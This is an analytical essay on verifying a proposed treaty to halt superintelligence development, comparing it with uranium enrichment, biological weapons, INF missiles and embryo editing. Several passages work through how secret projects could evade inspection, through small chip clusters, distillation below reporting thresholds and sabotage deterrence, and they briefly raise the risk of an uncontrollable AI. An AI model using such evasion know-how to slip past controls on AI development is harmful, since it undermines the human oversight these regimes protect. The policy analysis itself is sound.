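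Inspectors would have to watch people instead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview these researchers, track where they work, place auditors in high-risk organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. But many more people might contribute. About 70,000 attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge.

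Interviews would also produce many false alarms. Suppose ten of the 5,000 researchers work on a secret project, and interviewers correctly suspect nine of them but also wrongly suspect 5% of everyone else. About 250 of the 259 suspects would be innocent. A visit to a suspected data centre gives a much clearer answer, because inspectors can see whether it contains racks of chips.

The draft provides an indirect check on forbidden research. Inspectors would examine the code of every declared medium-sized run for methods that aren't on the approved list, and the technical body could test the resulting models. If models trained with 10²³ FLOP kept getting better, somebody would probably be doing forbidden research. These checks could reveal that methods had leaked into declared projects, but not what a fully secret project had learned.

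A research ban could still slow progress considerably even if countries couldn't fully verify it. Most researchers want legal jobs, funding and publications, and some important discoveries may depend on experiments at close to frontier scale, which are much harder to hide. The ban would therefore be better at restraining companies and universities than at proving that a rival government had no secret programme.

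AI systems that do research are a newer problem for the draft. In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing AI just by being run. They warned that once such models existed, a treaty would need more invasive controls on how people used them, and that verification might become impossible. A year later, Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of its model research. If a treaty froze training today but let companies run current models freely, companies could still use those models to do a large amount of research, and counting human researchers would no longer show how much research a country could do.

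### Less and less to hide

Better methods make a violation cheaper and easier to conceal. Suppose a forbidden model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train with today's methods, and a secret project wants to train it in 100 days. The table shows how many H100s the project would need if the research ban failed and efficiency kept improving. Scher and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, and the sixfold column uses a more recent estimate.

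| Years from now | Chips needed, threefold annual gain | Chips needed, sixfold annual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,600 | 11,600 |
| 1 | 3,900 | 1,900 |
| 2 | 1,300 | 320 |
| 3 | 430 | 54 |
| 4 | 140 | 9 |

At the faster rate, a project that satellites could probably find today would need fewer than 1,000 chips within about 17 months. Before the end of the fourth year, it would need no more than the 16 chips that anyone may keep. The number of chips needed would fall more slowly if the best methods work well only at large scale, but it could also drop suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. They worry that inspectors would get little warning of another such discovery.

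Models with open weights, which anyone can download, make a secret project even easier because it doesn't have to start from nothing. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many had released the weights. The draft acknowledges that nobody can stop people from using these models. Its lower limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training is meant to prevent major improvements to them, which Scher and colleagues consider feasible.

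The paper's own figures suggest that this limit would be hard to enforce. Sixteen H100s could perform 10²³ operations in 73 days. The cluster would break the reporting rule after the first week, but its owner would never have had to declare the chips.

The draft has no specific rule on distillation, which can require even less compute. Suppose someone collects 1 billion tokens of a strong model's answers and uses them to train an open model with 100 billion weights. The training would take about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, well below the reporting threshold, or about ten hours on 16 H100s. At $10 per million tokens, the answers would cost $10,000. A treaty could require AI services to watch for customers who collect answers on a large scale, but an order of this size would be small for many ordinary businesses.

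Distillation would give more people access to models that can help with AI research, though it wouldn't by itself produce a superintelligence from today's models. Every powerful model that a developer releases before a treaty therefore makes the treaty harder to enforce, and later inspections can't undo the release.

### When would Anthropic pause?

In its June report, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such a pause would require several well-resourced companies, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped and that nobody was secretly using the pause to get ahead. An agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

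These conditions are reasonable, but "expect" is weaker than a promise, and no existing inspection system could meet them. The company has said it will help develop one.

Anthropic also argues that AI is a harder case than earlier weapons because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and use general-purpose equipment. The training run is easier to conceal, but a data centre with 100,000 chips is at least as conspicuous as a silo. Inspectors would still learn much less from counting data centres than from counting silos, because a silo has only one use, while a data centre could be used to answer customers' questions one day and train a forbidden model the next. As methods improve, a secret project could also do without such a conspicuous building.

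### Fear of extinction and the prize for cheating

Imperfect verification might be enough if nobody wanted to cheat. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, including its builders. A national leader who believed this would have no reason to build one in secret. ControlAI, a group that lobbies governments to prohibit superintelligence, similarly presents it as a threat to every nation's security. On this view, governments would comply out of self-interest, and inspections would mainly reassure each government that the others understood the danger.

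Anthropic describes the opposite incentive, an "enormous" temptation to defect quietly and take the lead while others pause. Which incentive is stronger depends on how likely a leader thinks disaster is. Let p be the probability that a secret superintelligence destroys everyone, G the value to the cheater of succeeding, and L the loss from extinction, both compared with keeping to the treaty. Cheating pays on average if

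(1 − p) × G > p × L

or, equivalently, if p is below G/(G + L). If a leader considers extinction nine times as bad as victory is good, cheating pays whenever p is below 10%. That is about the figure that Scher and colleagues attribute to many experts. If extinction is 99 times as bad, p has to be below 1%.

Yudkowsky and Soares put p close to one, so by their estimate cheating is never worthwhile. But a treaty has to restrain even the least worried leader who has enough chips. President Trump treated superintelligence as a prize in his remarks to the United Nations in September. Beliefs could also change during a long pause. If a government's scientists told it that they had learned to control a superintelligence, its estimate of p would fall and it would be more tempted to cheat, just as the pause seemed to be achieving its purpose.

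Even leaders who don't fear extinction may want a treaty if their country is behind and they prefer a verified halt to losing the race. China therefore has more reason to join while it trails than the United States has while it leads. Whether a government joins for fear of extinction or of losing, it may still cheat if it thinks its rival is cheating. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders could have to choose between tolerating a possible secret project and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

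Shared fear could therefore help a treaty survive, but it is too uneven to replace inspections. It would be most useful inside secret projects. An engineer who believed the work might kill everyone would have a strong reason to report it, and even a carefully compartmentalised project needs many engineers.

### Enforcement by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain states without a treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and could go as far as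 bombing data centres. Each state would expect this response, so none would make the attempt.

The main advantage is that rivals don't have to trust each other or agree on terms. The paper argues that major powers are already in roughly this position, since each has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence and some ability to disrupt its development. It proposes making this position more stable by clarifying how states would escalate and by keeping data centres away from cities.

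Sabotage depends on detection as much as a treaty does, and a fast project leaves rivals little time to detect it. Suppose rivals have a 10% chance of discovering a secret project in any given month. Their chance of discovering a twelve-month project is 72%. If AI shortens the work to three months, the chance falls to 27%. A country that openly violated the limit, expelling its inspectors and using 100,000 H100s already on its territory, could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days.

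The threat also lacks a trigger as clear as a nuclear attack, because no agreed event separates ordinary AI development from a bid for dominance. Rivals who waited for proof of accelerating self-improvement might act too late, but acting early could start a war over an ordinary commercial model. The scheme also requires a state to attack first, perhaps on weak evidence and against a country with nuclear weapons, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack.

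Sabotage may not set a project back very far either. The target can store copies of its weights in several places, repair its chips and start again, and its researchers would keep their knowledge. The prospect of attack also encourages states to bury or scatter their data centres, which would make sabotage and inspections harder. Defenders of the idea can reply that sabotage need not destroy a project to deter it. Repeated delays might make an expensive race look pointless, especially if the attacker could corrupt a training run without the developer noticing for months.

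Scher and colleagues include sabotage in their proposed treaty. The threat of sabotage could otherwise lead countries to hide their chips, but members would have to gather them in known places, where others could watch them and, if necessary, disable them. Members would also agree in advance not to retaliate against a justified and proportionate attack. It is hard to imagine a nuclear power keeping that promise while foreign aircraft bombed its data centres. The provision is more credible for attacks on a smaller state's chips, or on chips that a criminal group has collected.

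### Where diplomacy stands

No government has proposed anything as strict as the draft treaty. The widest initiative so far is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September. Its first signatories were the president of the European Commission and leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa. The number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

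The Call asks companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release, and asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could "enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The Call sets no thresholds and doesn't say what states should do once convened. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the leaders' calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

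The first signatories did not include the United States or China, the two countries that the draft treaty treats as essential. But they did include the Netherlands, home to ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. If the Netherlands joined a treaty, it could help control the supply of these machines, which gives it more leverage than one would expect from its own AI industry.

Britain wants to bring in the larger powers through the G20, which includes both the United States and China. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could build itself without human control. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles for a proposed Manchester Compact, which Britain hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027:

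- People can direct AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The third principle could lead to the kind of inspection a limit would need, but none of the four principles caps capability or forbids research. Enikos's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, says the compact would have very little time to reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies.

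The United States and China have started to talk, mainly about avoiding accidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that after Presidents Trump and Xi met in September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

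CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the dialogue may be about AI in general, despite its name. A term that covers every chatbot would be useless in a treaty meant to forbid only the most capable systems.

Trump and Xi also differ in their public positions on AI. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes Trump as wanting to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain "under human control". Xi's phrase commits China to little, since it doesn't mention limits or inspections.

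Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement would also be very hard to verify, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation without reading it looks much like one who has studied it carefully.

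Scher and colleagues imagine a gradual route to their treaty, beginning with a joint American and Chinese declaration, followed by secure communication channels, confidential disclosures about data centres and advance notice of large training runs. Only then would the countries negotiate a training cap. The incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding resemble parts of the early stages, but none of the reported agreements requires either country to disclose a data centre or announce a training run. Governments could still fund tamper-resistant chips and trial inspections before they agree on a limit. If the chips take two to five years to develop, governments that wait for an agreement before starting will be unable to check compliance remotely when the agreement takes effect.

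## What happened when states drew similar lines for other technologies?

Governments have tried before to keep a useful technology while forbidding its most dangerous form. Four such attempts each resemble the AI problem in one respect. Uranium enrichment is a continuous process with a legal line partway along it. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but provides no inspectors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty gave inspectors intrusive access to missiles they could count. No worldwide treaty covers human embryo editing, but national laws and professional norms restrain it.

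### Where the work of enrichment goes

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Enrichment plants spin uranium gas in long chains of centrifuges to remove the uranium-238 bit by bit. Power stations typically use fuel enriched to up to 5% uranium-235, according to WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026). The 2015 agreement with Iran capped enrichment at 3.67%.

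Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as "highly enriched" under international definitions. The physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that a bomb becomes theoretically possible at about this level, but would need an impractically large mass of uranium. Weapon designers prefer enrichment above 90%, which keeps the bomb small.

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early, even though the levels look far apart. NTI's *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) illustrates this with 1,000 gumballs, 7 red ones for uranium-235 and 993 blue ones for uranium-238. Removing 860 blue gumballs raises the share of red ones to 5%. Removing another 105 raises it to 20%, and removing 27 more raises it to about 90%.

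Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) gives the standard formula:

S = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x/(1 − x))

P, W and F are the masses of the product, the depleted waste and the natural uranium feed, and p, w and f are their fractions of uranium-235. The energy and equipment needed are proportional to S.

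Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of 90% uranium from natural uranium at 0.711% and leaves 0.3% in the waste. It needs 218.25 kg of natural uranium and produces 217.25 kg of waste, so

S = 1.758 + 217.25 × 5.7713 − 218.25 × 4.8689 ≈ 193 units

If the plant stopped at 20% on the way, it would have 4.55 kg of material. Each kilogram would have taken 38.3 units, for a total of about 174 units, or 90% of the work. The table gives the same calculation for other levels.

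| Enrichment | Uranium needed for 1 kg at 90% | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0% |
| 3.67% (the Iran agreement's limit) | 27 kg | 64% |
| 5% (power-station fuel) | 19 kg | 71% |
| 20% (the start of "highly enriched") | 4.6 kg | 90% |
| 60% (Iran's highest level by 2025) | 1.5 kg | 98% |
| 90% (weapons-grade) | 1 kg | 100% |

A country that keeps to 3.67% has therefore done almost two-thirds of the work of enriching uranium to 90%. The negotiators knew this, so they also limited quantities. The Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance* lists a maximum stock of 300 kg and 5,060 operating centrifuges, all of Iran's oldest type. That stock would yield at most 11 kg at 90%, and Holdren estimates that an efficient bomb needs roughly 25 kg. The permitted centrifuges could do about 4,000 to 5,000 units of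 enrichment work a year, and producing 25 kg from natural uranium takes about 4,800. Iran would have needed about a year to make enough for one bomb, which gave other governments time to respond.

### Inspected, then abandoned

The agreement took effect in January 2016. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored uranium mines and centrifuge workshops as well as enrichment plants, so Iran would have had to duplicate much of its supply chain to build a secret plant. In early 2018 the IAEA reported that its inspectors spent 3,000 days a year in Iran, had fitted about 2,000 tamper-proof seals and collected hundreds of thousands of camera images a day. The agency's director said that Iran was keeping its commitments and that inspectors had reached every site they needed to visit.

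The United States withdrew two months later. President Trump objected, among other things, that the main limits would expire. Iran began abandoning its commitments in May 2019 and had stopped observing them altogether by February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In June 2022 it removed the agency's monitoring equipment. As a result, the agency lost its unbroken record of Iran's centrifuges and says it can't restore that record.

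By June 2025, Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Holdren calculates that raising all of it to 93% would take 1,500 units of enrichment work and yield enough for 11 to 14 weapons. Iran's plants could do at least 60,000 units a year, so in theory this would have taken about nine days. Building the weapons would have taken another month to a year.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in. The strikes wrecked the known enrichment plants but also ended most inspections. Iran agreed to restart inspections but cancelled the agreement after ten weeks, and the United States and Israel attacked again from February 2026 (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that inspectors had visited only the undamaged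 Bushehr power station in the previous quarter and that the highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for. Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

This suggests that bombing data centres may be a poor way to enforce AI limits. An attack can destroy equipment, but it also gives the targeted state a reason to expel the people who know where the rest is.

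About a dozen countries can enrich uranium on a significant scale, and a country that cheats successfully gains a nuclear deterrent. The world has so far survived such a failure of enforcement. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, but other countries have since deterred it from using one.

### A ban without inspectors

Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention would have banned research and allowed inspectors to visit suspected sites. The United States and the Soviet Union deleted both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testimony Leitenberg submitted to the US Congress in 2014. The treaty they signed in 1972 banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. But it permitted work on the same germs for peaceful purposes such as vaccines, so whether work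 was legal depended largely on its intent.

The Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its weapons programme a few months before signing. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research and production sites, many of them nominally civilian. Seven or eight factories were kept ready to make thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

One warning sign came in 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk and Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Documents published by the National Security Archive, an American research group, show that US analysts rejected this account and suspected that an accident had released spores into the air. They were right, but the United States had no power to inspect the site. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, it could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

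In 1989 the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain with proof that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty, as it had been for 14 years. American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow to close the programme as many as fifteen times in 1990 and 1991, without success. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and Russia agreed to open its military laboratories. Negotiations over access then collapsed, and three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

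Without inspections, a country that obeys a ban can't prove it. After the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, American agencies made this problem worse by using a double agent to tell Moscow that the programme was secretly continuing. Leitenberg concludes that the deception didn't influence the Soviet decision to arm, but it might have led a more cautious government to do so.

Most members of the Biological Weapons Convention appear to have obeyed it. This was easy for many of them because biological weapons are hard to control and of doubtful military use. Even the Soviet delivery systems could not reach the United States beyond Alaska. Members are now trying to add some form of verification. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini told delegates in 2026 that they had broken a "21-year-old deadlock" by putting the subject back on the agenda, CBW Events reports. NTI's *Biological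 Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* notes that their working group had only five negotiating days left, in December, to finish its recommendations for a conference in 2027.

### Missiles that inspectors could count

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

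Each side told the other how many missiles it had and where they were. Inspectors then checked the counts and watched the missiles being destroyed. During the first three years, they could also make up to 20 short-notice visits a year, the same number that the draft AI treaty would allow. They kept a permanent watch outside one missile factory in each country. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a legal long-range missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one, so American inspectors could X-ray containers leaving the factory.

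These inspections ended on schedule in 2001, when there was nothing left to count. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new banned cruise missile. Dan Coats, then US director of national intelligence, later explained how Russia had disguised the testing. Russia first tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher over less than 500 km. Either kind of test could pass as legal on its own, but together they allowed Russia to develop the banned missile.

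Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of installing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. The United States withdrew in August 2019. Its officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, could build as many such missiles as it liked.

The treaty lasted 31 years and eliminated every missile it was written to eliminate. It failed when one side developed a new weapon and the other, after complaining for five years, had no remedy except to leave. The failure was tolerable because neither country gained much from the banned missiles. Both already had aircraft and submarines that could hit the same targets, and both could build new missiles in response.

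### The first gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited at the embryo stage to try to make them resistant to HIV. Their descendants could inherit the changes, so most scientists thought no one should attempt such births until the technique was much safer. Chinese guidelines already prohibited the experiment but specified no criminal penalty.

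Nobody had stopped He Jiankui's experiment, although several foreign scientists had known something of the plan. Chinese investigators found that the team had forged its ethics approval. A third gene-edited child was born in 2019. That December, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It also convicted two colleagues.

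China then closed the gap in its law by making it a crime, from March 2021, to implant an edited human embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years. A 2020 survey led by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis found 75 countries that prohibited the practice and none that explicitly permitted it. A Russian scientist announced similar plans in 2019 but did not go ahead after officials called them premature.

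The norm held fairly well after the breach, even though thousands of fertility clinics and laboratories have most of the necessary skills. One reason is that a scientist who breaks it gains little except notoriety. That may change, because American start-ups began raising money for research on embryo editing in 2025. The harm from one breach, though serious for the children and possibly their descendants, doesn't spread to everyone else.

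### The four cases and AI

| | Clarity of the line | Ease of detection | Capable actors | Gain from cheating | Cost of one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | High; a percentage that inspectors can measure | High with access, low without | About a dozen states | High; a nuclear deterrent | Severe, but others can deter the cheater |
| Biological weapons | Low; depends on purpose | Low; weapons and vaccines use similar equipment | Dozens of states | Usually modest | From a local outbreak to a pandemic |
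| INF missiles | High; range and type of launcher | High for declared missiles, lower for new types | Two parties, plus states outside the treaty | Modest | Limited; rivals can respond |
| Germline editing | High; implanting an edited embryo | Low before someone talks | Thousands of clinics and laboratories | Low so far | Serious for a few families |
| Superintelligent AI | Low for capability, high for compute | High for large clusters, low for research | A few companies now, probably many more later | Very high | Unknown; possibly irreversible and worldwide |

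AI has mixed entries for clarity and detection. A government can count operations but has no agreed measure of superintelligence, and it can find large clusters but could easily miss a small research team. Both entries will get worse as training methods improve.

Those methods will also increase the number of capable actors. The leading companies are now mostly in the United States and China, which is an advantage over biology. The entry for gain reflects what governments and investors say they expect, from military superiority to control of much of the economy. They may be wrong, but the expectation is enough to tempt them. The harm from a failure is the least certain entry in the table, because a secret project might produce anything from a slightly better chatbot to a system that nobody can control.

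### What carries over

The Iran agreement is the most useful model, because its limits on level, stock and machines made up for one another's weaknesses. It also limited research, because better centrifuges would let a hidden plant use far fewer machines. For eight and a half years, Iran could test only one centrifuge of each of four advanced types with uranium. According to Holdren, a modern commercial centrifuge does about 50 times as much work as Iran's oldest type, so a hidden plant would need only about 100 of them to replace the 5,000 that Iran could openly run. Better AI training methods similarly reduce the hardware a hidden project needs, and the agreement is evidence that governments can accept limits on research for this reason.

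Inspections can also be cheap. The IAEA puts the cost of monitoring Iran under the agreement at €10.4 million a year, less than a tenth of the estimated price of one AI training run at California's threshold. A worldwide AI inspectorate would cost more, but the expense is unlikely to prevent one.

The precedents are less encouraging about stopping violations once they are detected. Western governments knew about the Soviet biological weapons programme from 1989 but couldn't close it. The United States knew about Russia's prohibited missile for at least five years before withdrawing from the INF Treaty. The Iran agreement let any party restore UN sanctions without facing a veto. European governments did so in September 2025, but inspectors still can't reach Iran's bombed nuclear sites. Parties to an AI agreement would have to respond to a violation within months, because a model can be trained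 and copied in that time.

In two of the four cases, the limit collapsed after a major power decided it was no longer worth keeping. An inspection system can ensure that the other states learn of such a decision early, but it cannot prevent one.

### Where the comparison breaks

The separative work needed to enrich uranium depends on the laws of thermodynamics. Under the same assumptions, a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% will take the same 193 units a century from now, so a limit that leaves a year's margin today can still leave one then if inspectors control the machines. No such law fixes how much compute a given AI capability needs, and better methods keep reducing the amount.

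A limit on AI also differs from a limit on uranium enrichment because a company that stops at the permitted level still has a model that can search for better training methods. Enriched uranium can't help a country design better centrifuges, so a country that stops at 3.67% enrichment is no closer to a bomb a year later.

The most serious difference is how many failures a limit can withstand. If one group a year tries to break a limit and inspectors stop 95% of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds over 20 years is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. That would be a good record for missiles, since rivals can answer each breach, but a disastrous one if a single breach leads to an uncontrollable superintelligence. To keep the 20-year risk below 10%, inspectors would have to stop about 99.5% of attempts, and none of the four precedents suggests that governments can do that.

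This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that every breach is fatal. If only one successful breach in ten led to disaster, inspectors who stopped 95% of attempts would keep the 20-year risk just below 10%. Breaches also differ in size, and a low limit would give inspectors a chance to catch a project before it became dangerous. Uranium inspectors can calculate how much enrichment work remains between the permitted level and a bomb, but regulators would have to set an AI limit without knowing at what level AI becomes dangerous.
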